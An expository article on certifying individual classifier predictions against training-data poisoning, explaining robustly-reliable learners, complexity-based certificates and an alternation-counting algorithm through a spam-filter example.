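# How complexity measures determine which classifier predictions can be certified

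## What it means to certify a single prediction

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to each input, such as spam or legitimate, benign or malignant. Machine learning systems derive such rules from labelled examples, and developers usually judge them by their average error on new inputs, which is weak evidence about any single prediction. In learning theory, a certificate is a mathematical proof about a single prediction. It can prove that tampering with the training data, up to some limit, could not have changed the predicted label. A stronger certificate proves that the label is correct. This always requires assumptions, typically a cap on how many training examples are corrupt and some restriction on what the true rule can look like. Recent work expresses that restriction as a limit on the rule's complexity, so which predictions can be certified depends on how one measures complexity.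 The older theory, which restricts the true rule to a fixed set of candidates, comes first here because the newer theory repairs a defect in it.

### A spam filter and its attackers

An email provider trains a spam filter on messages that users have labelled as spam or legitimate. These labelled messages form the training set. Before training, the provider fixes a hypothesis class, the set of classifiers from which the training procedure may choose. One simple class contains every rule that gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a message and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) then selects from the class a classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. Theorists often treat ERM as an oracle, a black box that takes in any labelled dataset and returns a best-fitting classifier, regardless of how much computation this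 requires.

User reports are easy to forge. Securelist, a security publication, describes how spam groups marked large amounts of spam as "not spam" to try to contaminate the training data of Google's spam classifier. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical filter, useless. They also used "focused" attacks to keep a victim from receiving specific emails. Focused attacks are instance-targeted poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training data to cause an error on one chosen test point. The filter's average accuracy may hardly change, which makes the damage hard to notice.

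The target function is the unknown true rule, which labels every clean example correctly. The clean set S holds the m training examples before poisoning, and the observed set S' is the data the learner receives. The poisoning budget b is the largest number of corrupted examples that a certificate allows for. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) writes the budget as a fraction η of the training set, so that b = ηm. In its model, the attacker knows the test point in advance, chooses which examples to corrupt, and may replace an example's content as well as its label. The corruptions may differ from one test point to the next. The learner sees only S' and does not know which test point is under attack, so a guarantee has to hold for every possible test point at once.

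### Stability and correctness

Most earlier theoretical work on targeted poisoning produced stability certificates. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) formally define these certificates for attackers who replace examples as well as those who can only flip labels, add examples or remove them. Their certifying learner outputs a label y and a lower bound on the budget an attacker would need to change it. The bound must hold "regardless of y being a correct prediction or not". They chose this definition partly because a learner usually cannot be sure that its prediction is right. Defences that take a majority vote over classifiers trained on separate portions of the data produce certificates of this type.

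Balcan and colleagues use an extreme case to show that a prediction can be stable and still wrong. A learner that always outputs the "all-negative" classifier labels every message legitimate, whatever the training data contain. No amount of poisoning changes its output, so it earns a stability certificate of any size on every message. If 40 of the next 100 messages are spam, it mislabels all 40, all with certificates. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* that a constant function also always qualifies as robust when an attacker alters the test input instead of the training data.

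A correctness certificate rules out such learners. In the 2022 definition, the learner outputs a label and a robustness level η for each test point. The label must match the target function's label whenever the target function belongs to the hypothesis class and the attacker has corrupted at most an η fraction of the training set. A negative η means that the learner abstains and gives no certificate. The all-negative learner fails this test unless the all-negative function is the only one in the class, because any other function in the class could be the target and would label some message as spam.

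Stability certificates still have one advantage, which is that they require no assumption about the true rule, because a proof of stability concerns only the learning algorithm. A correctness certificate no longer holds if the target function lies outside the class. For example, if the real difference between spam and legitimate mail depends on word order but the class contains only word-weight rules, the certified label can be wrong even with no poisoning. Balcan and colleagues reduce this dependence in an extension to the case where no classifier in the class is perfect even on clean data. Their weaker guarantee is that an attacker within the budget can cause a confident mistake only on points where every low-error classifier in the class is also mistaken, so its value still depends on the class.

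### Answering only where the candidates agree

The method behind correctness certificates is older than the concern with poisoning. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) wanted learning algorithms that output a program with three possible answers, "Yes", "No" and "I don't know". They called an algorithm reliable if the program's "Yes" and "No" answers are never wrong. One of their examples is the tax definition of a dependent. They accept that the program may be unable to classify a taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter, but they want it to answer "I don't know" rather than give a wrong answer.

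A program that outputs "I don't know" on every input never errs, so reliability alone is easy to achieve. Rivest and Sloan therefore also required usefulness, meaning that, with high probability over the training examples, the program rarely abstains. Their algorithm keeps a list of all candidate formulas consistent with the examples and answers only when they all agree. Since the true formula is on the list, a unanimous answer must be correct.

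El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked out how far this approach can go on clean data. Their strategy rejects a point whenever two classifiers that perfectly fit the training set disagree on it. They proved that no strategy with guaranteed zero error can accept more points, because either classifier might be the target function, so any answer on a rejected point could be wrong.

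The share of points a learner can accept depends heavily on the class and the data. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that for a finite class, the rejected share shrinks at a rate of 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. Infinite classes have no such general guarantee, even linear classifiers, which separate the two labels with a flat boundary. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that when the data lie on two facing arcs, a linear classifier's accepted share is zero at any finite sample size. Linear classifiers do allow an efficient check of a single point. The learner adds the test point to the training set, once with each label, and checks whether a flat boundary can still separate the labels perfectly. If it can in both cases, the learner must reject the point.

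### The 2022 learner, step by step

Some examples in the poisoned set S' are false, so even the target function may make mistakes on it. A learner that keeps only classifiers with no errors on S' could therefore discard the target function. Balcan and colleagues' learner instead keeps every classifier in the class whose error on S' is at most η, the poisoning budget. It certifies a label for a test point x only if all the kept classifiers give x that label. The points on which they all agree form the agreement region.

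If the attacker replaced at most an η fraction of the examples, the target function makes mistakes on S' only at the replaced ones. Its error on S' is therefore at most η, so the learner has kept it. All the kept classifiers give x the same label, so that label is the true one.

An infinite class is impossible to search one classifier at a time, but ERM gets around this. For each label y, let ε_y be the lowest error on S' that any classifier in the class can achieve while labelling x as y. To find it:

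1. Add m+1 copies of x, all with label y, to the observed set of m examples.
2. Run ERM on the enlarged set. A classifier that labels x differently makes at least m+1 mistakes on the copies alone, while one that labels x as y makes at most m mistakes in total. ERM therefore returns a classifier that labels x as y and, among those, makes the fewest mistakes on S'.
3. Repeat with the other label.

If ε₀ and ε₁ are equal, the learner abstains. Otherwise it outputs the label with the smaller error, at robustness level

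η = max(ε₀, ε₁) − 1/m.

Error rates on m examples are multiples of 1/m, so this is the highest error threshold that still excludes every classifier that predicts the opposite label.

Suppose the provider has 1,000 reports and wants to certify one incoming message. The best classifier that labels it spam makes 4 mistakes on the reports, and the best one that labels it legitimate makes 31. The learner outputs "spam" with η = 0.030. If the target function is in the class, the message can be legitimate only if at least 31 of the reports are corrupt. Under the same assumption, at least 4 reports are corrupt whichever label is right, since no classifier in the class makes fewer than 4 mistakes.

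ERM amounts to training, so the provider would have to train the filter twice for every email that arrives. Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, regard this as generally impractical even when ERM is efficient, and for linear separators (the linear classifiers of the previous section) there is no generally efficient ERM oracle. Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for linear separators under isotropic log-concave distributions, a family that includes the standard Gaussian. It assumes a weaker attacker, who controls a random selection of the training examples and cannot choose which ones to corrupt. The share of points it leaves uncertified in d dimensions grows roughly as η√d, up to logarithmic factors.

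### How many points stay certified

The learner's output depends on S', which the attacker can influence. An attacker who stays within the budget cannot cause a certified error but may be able to cause an abstention, for instance by corrupting reports until a competitor's message no longer receives a certificate. A provider deciding whether to deploy the filter would therefore want to know which test points keep their certificates under every attack within the budget.

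Balcan and colleagues identify this set exactly. A test point keeps its certificate at level η under every permitted attack if and only if it gets the same label from every classifier in the class that disagrees with the target function on at most a 2η fraction of the clean set. They prove that their learner certifies every such point and that no learner meeting the definition can guarantee a certificate anywhere else, so their learner is optimal at every budget.

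The 2 in this result arises because relabelling one example can both remove a mistake from a rival classifier and add one to the target function. Suppose a rival disagrees with the target function on 40 of 1,000 clean examples. Before the attack, the target function makes no mistakes and the rival makes 40. After the attacker relabels 20 of the disputed examples to match the rival, both make 20 mistakes. The learner would receive the same set if the rival were the true rule and an attacker had relabelled the other 20 disputed examples. Any certified label for a point where the two classifiers differ would be wrong in one of these situations, so a learner facing a budget of 20 replacements has to abstain there. With 41 disputed examples, the attack fails because the rival still makes at least 21 mistakes after 20 replacements, so the learner discards it.

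Blum and Saless consider a weaker attacker, who can only add examples, and the 2 becomes a 1. Added examples leave all the clean ones in place, so a rival with 21 mistakes on the clean set has at least 21 on the observed set and falls outside a budget of 20. If this attacker wants to force abstentions, its best strategy is to add nothing. Extra examples can only shrink the set of classifiers the learner has to consider, and the learner must allow for fake examples even when there are none. Budgets from the two models are therefore not directly comparable.

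Turning the exact result into a share of future inputs requires a random clean sample and an allowance ε for sampling error. Let δ be the probability that the sample is unrepresentative. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner still certifies at least the points where all classifiers within distance 2η + ε of the target function agree. Distance is now measured over the whole data distribution. The required sample size is of order (1/ε²)(D + ln(1/δ)), where D is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is.

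Balcan and colleagues work this through for linear separators when the data are uniform over the unit ball in d dimensions. The calculation uses the disagreement coefficient, which bounds how fast the disputed part of the space grows as one admits classifiers further from the target function. Here it is at most π√d, so the disputed share is at most

π√d × (2η + ε).

With 9 dimensions, 1% poisoning and 0.1% sampling error, this is π × 3 × 0.021, or about 0.20. At least 80% of test points therefore keep their certificates, whichever points the attacker targets.

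That number is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. In the same 9 dimensions, the formula guarantees at least about 61% at 2% poisoning and only 5% at 5% poisoning. With 100 dimensions and 1% poisoning, it guarantees 34%. The true shares may be higher. A sampling error of 0.1% also requires many samples, because 1/ε² is a million even before multiplying by the VC dimension and any constant. The result also relies heavily on the uniform distribution. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's two-arc example, the same kind of classifier has zero coverage even without an attacker.

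A provider cannot compute any of this directly, since it has neither the clean set nor the target function. Balcan and colleagues offer a more conservative estimate that uses only the observed set S'. If all classifiers with error at most 3η on S' agree on a point, that point keeps its certificate under every attack of size η. The extra η covers the attack that may already have happened. They suggest using the estimate in federated learning, where many machines jointly train a model and an attacker may control machines holding a known fraction of the data. The operator could check in advance whether the abstention rate would be tolerable and, if not, collect more data or secure more machines.

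### Where flexible classes fail

All of these guarantees depend on the class being small enough that the classifiers in it that fit the data well agree on some points. Blum and Saless point out that if two classifiers in the class fit the observed set perfectly but give x different labels, then ε₀ and ε₁ are both zero and the learner must abstain on x, even at a budget of zero. A better algorithm would not help, because the optimality result applies to every learner that meets the definition.

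In the extreme case, the class contains every possible function from messages to labels. Suppose the training set has no contradictory labels. If a function fits this set perfectly, changing its label on one unseen message gives another function in the class that fits equally well. The learner therefore abstains on every message outside the training set. Even a message that appears once in the training set can be certified only at budget zero, because a function can give it the opposite label while making only one mistake on the set.

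Gao and colleagues attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two types of neural network on real datasets. They found that methods with high ordinary accuracy, including convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They tentatively suggest that more complex models fit the training data more closely, which makes it easier for an attacker to mislead them at one specific point. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common ways to restrain such models, did not help. These results hint that flexibility is also a weakness in practice, but they do not confirm the theory because the experiments measured attacks and not certificates.

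The 2022 learner's certificates are all conditional on the true rule being in the class the user chooses. A small class produces many certificates, but that assumption is doubtful. A very large class makes the assumption safe but allows almost no certificates. Suppose a new message is surrounded by 500 nearly identical ones, all of which users have reported as spam. If the class is sufficiently flexible, the learner abstains, because some function in the class labels all 500 as spam and the new message as legitimate. Most people would dismiss that function as contrived. Under the 2022 definition, they can do so only by removing it from the class. Blum and Saless provide another way by assigning each classifier a complexity.

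## How a complexity measure produces a certificate

A complexity measure assigns each classifier a number, which is higher for less natural classifiers. For a filter that looks only at how many links a message contains, complexity could be the number of times the label switches as the number of links grows. A filter that flags every message with more than ten links switches once. If it makes an exception for messages with exactly 21 links, it switches three times. With such a measure, the hypothesis class can contain every possible function, and the user no longer has to remove the contrived ones, as long as the measure gives them high numbers.

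### A label with two complexity levels

Blum and Saless (2026), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners*, the published version of the 2025 paper discussed above, make the measure part of the certificate. Their learner trains on the observed set S'. It then takes a test point x and a poisoning budget b, and returns a label y with two complexity levels, c_low and c_high. The definition sets one condition for each level:

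- **c_low:** some classifier of complexity c_low labels x as y and makes at most b mistakes on S'.
- **c_high:** no classifier of complexity below c_high gives x a different label and makes at most b mistakes on S'.

The certificate follows from the condition on c_high. If the attacker has corrupted at most b examples, the target function makes at most b mistakes on S'. If its complexity is also below c_high, it cannot give x a label other than y, so y is the true label.

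The condition on c_low shows when a certificate is empty. Suppose no classifier with complexity below 4 fits the data within the budget. A learner could then return either label with a c_high of 4, because no such classifier exists to contradict it. But it would also have to report a c_low of at least 4, and Blum and Saless treat any output with c_high ≤ c_low as an abstention.

The generic algorithm has two steps:

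1. Among all classifiers with at most b mistakes on S', find the simplest. Its label for x is y, and its complexity is c_low.
2. Among all classifiers with at most b mistakes on S' that give x a different label, find the simplest. Its complexity is c_high.

If the simplest explanations for two labels are equally complex, the learner abstains. Blum and Saless's poster about the work shows "I don't know!" for such ties.

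When the measure depends only on the classifier, the learner can find the simplest classifier once, at training time, but it needs a new search for each test point x to find the simplest classifier that disagrees with that one at x. Blum and Saless define an oracle for these searches, called empirical complexity minimisation. This counterpart of ERM takes a dataset and a mistake budget b, and returns the simplest classifier that makes at most b mistakes on the dataset. To force a particular label on x, the learner again adds copies of x with that label, this time b+1 of them. Blum and Saless acknowledge that their guarantees can in general require a great deal of computation. Their paper presents theorems and algorithms but no experiments.

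### One message, many budgets

Suppose the email provider has 1,000 reports and one new message. The table shows the fewest mistakes a classifier can make on the reports, for each limit on its complexity and each label it could give the new message.

| Complexity at most | Fewest mistakes if it labels the message spam | Fewest mistakes if it labels the message legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70 |
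| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 12 | 35 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of 5 corrupt reports, the simplest classifier that labels the message spam has complexity 3, and the simplest one that labels it legitimate has complexity 6. The learner returns "spam" with levels 3 and 6. The provider can rely on this label if it believes that at most 5 reports are corrupt and that the true rule is simpler than 6. With a budget of 10, the label is the same but the levels are 3 and 4, so the provider has to believe that the true rule is simpler than 4. A larger budget admits more classifiers, so it can lower the second level, c_high, but never raise it.

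At a budget of 60, both labels need complexity 1 and the learner abstains. At 75 it issues a certificate again, but for "legitimate", with levels 0 and 1. This does not contradict the certificate for "spam" at a budget of 5, because no target function could satisfy the assumptions of both. A rule of complexity 0 makes at least 70 mistakes on the reports, so it can be the target function only if at least 70 reports are corrupt, and a budget of 5 rules that out.

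The table also shows how the new learner relates to the 2022 one. The classifiers of complexity at most 3 form a hypothesis class, which is contained in the class of complexity at most 4, and so on. Given the class of complexity at most 3, the 2022 learner finds 3 mistakes for "spam" and 20 for "legitimate", so it certifies "spam" against up to 19 corrupt reports. With complexity at most 5, it certifies "spam" against up to 5. With complexity at most 6, it finds a perfect fit for both labels and abstains. The 2022 learner uses one row, which the user must pick beforehand, and returns a budget. The new learner takes a budget and searches down the columns, which amounts to running the 2022 learner on the whole nested family at once. Blum and Saless note that their algorithms can also return the results for every budget as a table.

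### Why no learner can certify more

For an observed set S', budget b and complexity level c, the certified region is the set of test points for which c_low ≤ c < c_high. Let F be the set of classifiers that have complexity at most c and make at most b mistakes on S', and suppose that F is not empty. Blum and Saless prove that the generic algorithm certifies exactly the agreement region of F, and that no learner satisfying the definition certifies any point outside it.

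No learner can certify a point x outside the agreement region at level c. Two classifiers in F give x different labels, so at least one of them contradicts whatever label the learner returns. Because that classifier has complexity at most c and stays within the budget, the condition on c_high prevents the learner from reporting a c_high above c, which certification at level c requires.

The generic algorithm certifies every point x on which all classifiers in F agree. F contains at least one classifier, and the simplest classifier within the budget is at least as simple as that one, so it also belongs to F. The algorithm therefore returns the label on which F agrees, with c_low ≤ c. Any classifier within the budget that labels x differently lies outside F, so its complexity exceeds c. Hence c_high > c, and x is certified.

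The algorithm never uses the number c, so the same output is optimal at every complexity level. The provider can look at the two levels first and then decide how much simplicity to assume. Deciding afterwards doesn't weaken the certificate, because the certificate is deduced from stated assumptions and involves no probability. In statistical testing, by contrast, choosing a threshold after seeing the result would undermine the guarantee.

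### What an attacker can still change

The theorem takes the observed set as given, but the attacker influences that set. For measures that depend only on the classifier, Blum and Saless also identify the points that stay certified under every attack that adds at most b examples. They set the complexity level at c*, the complexity of the target function. A point then stays certified if and only if every classifier with complexity at most c* and at most b mistakes on the clean set gives it the same label.

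As with a fixed class, the certified region is smallest when this attacker adds nothing, because extra examples can only rule out rivals. They can only raise the entries in the table. Fake examples can make the data look more complicated and raise c_low, but never above c*, because the target function stays within the budget.

An attacker who can replace examples can also remove those that a rival function misclassifies. The result of Balcan and colleagues then applies to the class of functions with complexity at most c*, so rivals that differ from the target function on as many as 2b clean examples also prevent the provider from certifying some predictions.

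Replacement can thus leave the provider with fewer certificates, but the remaining ones are still correct. The proof that a certified label is correct uses only one fact about the attack, that the target function makes at most b mistakes on the observed set. This holds whether the attacker flips b labels or replaces b examples. Deleting clean examples causes no mistakes, so even unlimited deletion leaves the certificates sound, although it usually leaves fewer of them. An honest error, such as a user clicking the wrong button, uses up one unit of the budget, just as an attacker's forged report would.

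### Measures that depend on the data

So far, a classifier's complexity has been a fixed number. Blum and Saless distinguish four kinds of complexity measure by what the number may depend on besides the classifier.

A data-independent measure depends only on the classifier. Two examples are the number of decision changes and the degree of a polynomial whose sign gives the label.

A measure can also depend on the test point. Blum and Saless use the inverse of the local margin, which is the distance from the test point to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. A classifier that makes a tiny exception around one message is very complex at that message but may be simple elsewhere. Each test point has its own ranking of classifiers, and so its own nested family of classes. The soundness argument for flips and replacements still holds because the measure does not depend on the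 training data.

Other measures depend on the training data. For data on a line, Blum and Saless define the interval probability mass, which penalises decision regions that contain few examples. If an interval with a constant label holds k of the n training examples, it adds n/(k+1) to the complexity. With 100 examples, a classifier whose three intervals hold 34, 33 and 33 of them has a complexity of about 9. If the intervals hold 50, 1 and 49, the complexity is about 54, of which the interval with a single example contributes 50. Both classifiers change their decision twice, so they would be equally complex if complexity were measured by the number of decision changes.

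Finally, a measure can depend on both the training data and the test point. For example, the inverse of the global margin uses the smallest distance to the decision boundary over all clean training examples and the test point.

A complexity measure that uses the training data should be computed on the clean set, but the learner sees only the observed set. If the attacker has added at most b examples, the clean set is the observed set with some b or fewer examples removed. There are many such candidate sets, and a classifier's complexity may differ between them. Blum and Saless use the classifier's lowest complexity among the candidate sets it labels perfectly.

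Using the lowest complexity over all candidate clean sets makes the certificate more cautious. Suppose the target function's boundary is at least 2 units away from every clean example and from the test point, so that its complexity is 1/2. The attacker then adds one correctly labelled example at a distance of 0.01 from the boundary, which raises the complexity measured on the observed set to 100. A learner that used this number could dismiss the target function as too complex and certify the wrong label to a user who rightly believes that its complexity is below 10. Leaving out the added example brings the complexity back to 1/2. The learner does not know which example the attacker added, so it can dismiss a rival only if the rival is too complex on every candidate clean set. The optimality proof for a given observed set holds without changes when this lowest value replaces a fixed complexity.

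The candidate sets depend on what the attacker can do. If the attacker replaces examples, the clean set includes examples the learner has never seen. If the attacker flips labels, it includes every observed example, some with a different label. A certificate based on the training data therefore needs a separate argument for each type of attack. Blum and Saless give an algorithm for the interval probability mass when the attacker flips labels.

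### The belief the user has to supply

If the attacker stayed within the budget, the target function makes at most b mistakes on the observed set. Its complexity is therefore at least c_low, the complexity of the simplest classifier that makes at most b mistakes on that set. This lower bound doesn't require assuming that the target function is simple.

We cannot prove from the data that the true rule's complexity is below c_high. By construction, some classifier of complexity c_high labels x differently and makes at most b mistakes on the observed set. If that classifier were the true rule and an attacker had added the examples it gets wrong, the learner would have received the same data. More reports may raise c_high, but the same argument applies to the new value. The argument fails only when no such classifier exists. If x appears at least b+1 times in the training data with the label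 y, every classifier that labels x differently makes more than b mistakes, so we can certify y without assuming that the true rule is simple.

Statistics has a similar asymmetry. Donoho's *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* shows that a sample can support the claim that "the underlying distribution has at least three modes", where a mode is a peak. A sample cannot provide an upper limit, because the true distribution may have many more peaks that are too small to show up in it. Donoho's procedure takes the smallest number of peaks among all distributions close enough to the observed one, which closely resembles how c_low takes the lowest complexity among all classifiers within b mistakes.

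The belief that the true rule is simpler than c_high must therefore come from the user. The 2022 learner also depends on an unverifiable belief, that the target function belongs to the chosen class, but the newer learner does not require the user to fix one class for all predictions. It outputs how simple the true rule must be for each prediction to be guaranteed, which can vary a great deal. In the spam example, the output at a budget of 5 has levels 3 and 6, so the label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule has complexity 3, 4 or 5. At a budget of 0, the levels are 5 and 6, so the label is guaranteed to be correct only if the complexity is exactly 5. A provider with only a rough sense of how complicated spam rules are has much more reason to trust the output at a budget of 5, provided it also believes the higher budget is enough.

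The theorems hold for almost any complexity measure, including absurd ones. In the earlier example, a new message is surrounded by 500 nearly identical ones that users have reported as spam. One could define a measure that gives complexity 0 to the function that labels all 500 as spam and the new message as legitimate, and a higher number to every other function. If that function fits the remaining reports, the learner certifies "legitimate". The certificate is formally valid, but nobody has reason to believe its assumption. The substance of the assumption is how the measure ranks the classifiers, because changing their order can change which points a learner can certify. Doubling every complexity has no such effect, since the user's threshold doubles too.

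### Older uses of ranked classifiers

Learning theorists ranked classifiers by complexity long before anyone used the ranking to certify single predictions. In structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, sets out, the user arranges classifiers in nested classes of increasing VC dimension. For each class, the learner finds the classifier with the lowest training error. It then adds a penalty that grows with the VC dimension h and shrinks with the number of examples m:

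√[(h(ln(2m/h) + 1) − ln δ) / m],

where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The learner picks the class with the smallest sum, which is an upper bound on the classifier's error rate on new inputs.

Suppose there are 100,000 examples and two classes of classifiers, with VC dimensions 10 and 50, and the user allows a failure probability of 2.5% for each. The best classifier in the simpler class has a training error of 6%, and the best in the more complex class has 4%. The penalties are about 3.4 and 6.8 percentage points, so the bounds are 9.4% and 10.8%. The learner chooses the simpler class although it fits the data less well.

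A bound of 9.4% on the error rate gives no guarantee for any particular message. Changing the classifier's label on a single message that almost never occurs would barely change the error rate. Vapnik also describes a local version, which minimises the error in a neighbourhood around a chosen point. On a test set of 2,007 postal digits, a neural network trained only to minimise training error misclassified 5.1%, two methods based on structural risk minimisation misclassified 4.1% and 3.95%, and the local version misclassified 3.3%. The local version is closer to a measure that depends on the test point, but its bound is still an average over the neighbourhood.

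The two approaches also rest on different assumptions. Structural risk minimisation requires the training examples to be independent random draws from the same source as future inputs, and a poisoning attacker violates this requirement. It does not require the true rule to be simple. Sterkenburg argues in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that the method's preference for simplicity is justified instead as a means to reliable error bounds. The user may also weight the classes by preference when dividing the failure probability among them. *Reliable and Efficient Inference of Bayesian Networks from Sparse Data* stresses that the resulting bound does not depend on reading these weights as probabilities that a class is the right one. If the true rule is far more complex than the chosen class, the bound still holds, though a high training error may make it useless. A correctness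 certificate needs no random sampling and tolerates an attacker, but the certified label can be wrong if the true rule is at least as complex as c_high.

In 1998 Shawe-Taylor and colleagues extended structural risk minimisation to rankings that depend on the training data. Their "luckiness" framework is based on the observation that some samples make it easier to pick a good classifier. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that classical bounds give the same guarantee to any two classifiers from the same class with equal training error, even if one sample was much more informative. A luckiness function scores each classifier on the training sample, and a higher score gives a tighter bound. The main example is the margin, which also underlies two of Blum and Saless's measures.

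A score can serve as a luckiness function only if it meets a condition that Herbrich and Williamson describe in *Algorithmic Luckiness*. Given a second sample as large as the first, a classifier's luckiness on the first sample must, with high probability, limit how many ways the classifiers at least as lucky can label both samples together. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) notes that functions meeting this condition are quite difficult to find, apart from those based on the margin and on a version of the VC dimension computed from the sample. The condition is meant to ensure that what the learner sees in a random sample carries over to new data. Correctness certificates don't need it because they involve no claim about random samples. Blum and Saless can therefore use measures that luckiness theory could not, but no theorem justifies the ranking, and the user has to judge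 whether a true rule above c_high is implausible.

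## Counting decision changes along a line

The number of decision changes, used in the previous section for a link-counting filter, is the easiest complexity measure to picture. It applies when each input is a single number, such as the length of an email, and counts how often a classifier's label changes as the input increases from minus infinity to infinity. Blum and Saless call it the number of alternations. A rule that gives every email the same label has complexity 0, and one that flags only medium-length emails has complexity 2.

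Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) already used this ranking in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, where they tested methods for choosing a model's complexity on classes of functions with "at most d alternations of label". They chose this problem because it is a rare case in which one can efficiently find the classifier with the fewest training errors, and their dynamic programme finds it in nearly linear time. Certifying a prediction requires a similar search for each possible label of the test point, but this search looks for the fewest label changes possible within a given number of training errors.

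### Working inwards from both ends

There are infinitely many classifiers, but only the labels they assign to the training points and the test point matter. For a given choice of labels, the simplest classifier changes its decision exactly once between neighbouring points with different labels and never between neighbours with the same label. The task is therefore to choose labels that switch as rarely as possible along the line while contradicting at most b training examples.

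Dynamic programming builds up the answer from shorter strings. Sort the n training points from left to right. For each label s, let L_s[i][j] be the fewest changes in any labelling of the first i points that gives point i the label s and makes at most j mistakes. Let s̄ be the other label, and let e be 0 if the observed label of point i is s and 1 if it is s̄. Then

L_s[i][j] = min( L_s[i−1][j−e], L_s̄[i−1][j−e] + 1 ).

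The first term keeps the label of the previous point and the second switches it. If the observed label of point i is not s, either choice uses up one mistake. An entry with a negative mistake count is infinite, and L_s[0][j] is 0 for every j from 0 upwards. A second pair of tables, R_s, does the same from right to left. (The pseudocode in the 2025 version of Blum and Saless's paper has a misprint in the case of a negative example. Followed literally, it finds no change in a plus followed by a minus.)

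The learner fills these tables once, at training time. With 10,000 training points and budgets up to 10, they have 440,000 entries, each of which takes one comparison.

When a test point arrives between training points i and i+1, the learner works out what each side costs if the test point has label y:

ℓ_y(j) = min( L_y[i][j], L_ȳ[i][j] + 1 )

r_y(j) = min( R_y[i+1][j], R_ȳ[i+1][j] + 1 )

The added 1 is the change needed to join the test point to a neighbour with the other label. The learner then tries every way of splitting the budget between the two sides:

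C_y(b) = min over j = 0, …, b of ℓ_y(j) + r_y(b−j).

The method returns the label with the smaller total, c_low. The other label's total is c_high. A binary search finds the test point's place in the order, which takes about 14 comparisons for 10,000 points, and the number of remaining steps is proportional to b. The 2022 learner, by comparison, has to train twice for every email. Blum and Saless note that the method extends to more than two labels.

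Real data often contain ties, such as several emails of the same length. A classifier must give tied examples the same label, so the learner should treat them as one point and let e be the number whose observed label is not s. If the test point is tied with training examples, the learner subtracts the mistakes at that position from the budget before splitting the rest.

### An example with fifteen training points

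Blum and Saless illustrate the measure with seven positive and eight negative training points:

+ − − + + [test] + + − + − − + − − −

The table shows the cost of each side for up to three mistakes.

| Mistakes allowed on that side | Left side, test point + | Right side, test point + | Left side, test point − | Right side, test point − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
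| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With a budget of 3, the best way to label the test point "+" is to allow one mistake on the left and two on the right, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2 changes. The best total for "−" is 2 + 2 = 4, with the same split. The learner returns "+" with levels 2 and 4. Repeating this for every budget gives the full result:

| Budget | Fewest changes if the test point is + | Fewest changes if the test point is − | Output |
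|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | +, [7, 9) |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | +, [5, 7) |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | +, [3, 5) |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | +, [2, 4) |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | +, [1, 3) |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | +, [1, 2) |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | abstain |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | −, [0, 1) |
| 8 or more | 0 | 0 | abstain |

The label flips because a larger budget lets a classifier misclassify the test point's neighbours. The two nearest points on each side are positive. With a small budget, a classifier that labels the test point "−" usually has to make an exception in the middle of this cluster, which adds two changes. At a budget of 4, the simplest fit labels everything up to the fourth point on the right "+" and everything after it "−". At a budget of 6, a classifier can label the leftmost point "+" and all the others "−", so the two labels tie at one change. At 7, it can label everything "−" and count all seven positive examples as corrupt. Labelling everything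 "+" would make eight mistakes, so the prediction becomes "−", the majority label.

The certificate at a budget of 7 is valid, but few users would accept its assumptions that the true rule never changes and that nearly half of the examples may be corrupt. The certificate at a budget of 4 allows for fewer corrupt examples and covers true rules with one or two changes.

At any budget of 8 or more, both constant rules are allowed, so both labels have complexity 0 and no certificate is possible. The table in Blum and Saless's paper, which their poster repeats, instead gives "−" with [0, 1) at a budget of 8 and a tie at complexity 1 for budgets from 9 to 16. Those entries do not match the fifteen points they draw.

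### Every budget at once

A user who is unsure about the budget may want the output for every budget up to a maximum b_max. The formula for C_y(b) adds pairs of entries from two sequences and keeps the smallest sum for each total budget b, an operation called min-plus convolution. Computing this directly takes on the order of b_max² steps.

*Faster Min-Plus Product for Monotone Instances* (Chi, Duan and colleagues, 2022) gives a randomised algorithm that takes n^1.5 steps, up to logarithmic factors, for two increasing sequences of n integers of size at most order n. The sequences here never increase, because allowing more mistakes never requires more changes, so Blum and Saless reverse them before applying the algorithm. This takes about (b_max + c_max)^1.5 steps, where c_max is the largest entry in the tables.

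The algorithm first rounds the entries to a coarse scale and solves the coarse problem, which narrows down the pairs that could give each minimum. It then uses the entries as exponents in polynomials. Multiplying two powers adds their exponents, so one fast polynomial multiplication computes the sums for all pairs at once. To keep the exponents small, the algorithm reduces the coarse values modulo a random prime. Some pairs then match by accident, and the algorithm has to subtract their terms. Equal coarse values are adjacent in a monotone sequence, so it can process these false matches in groups.

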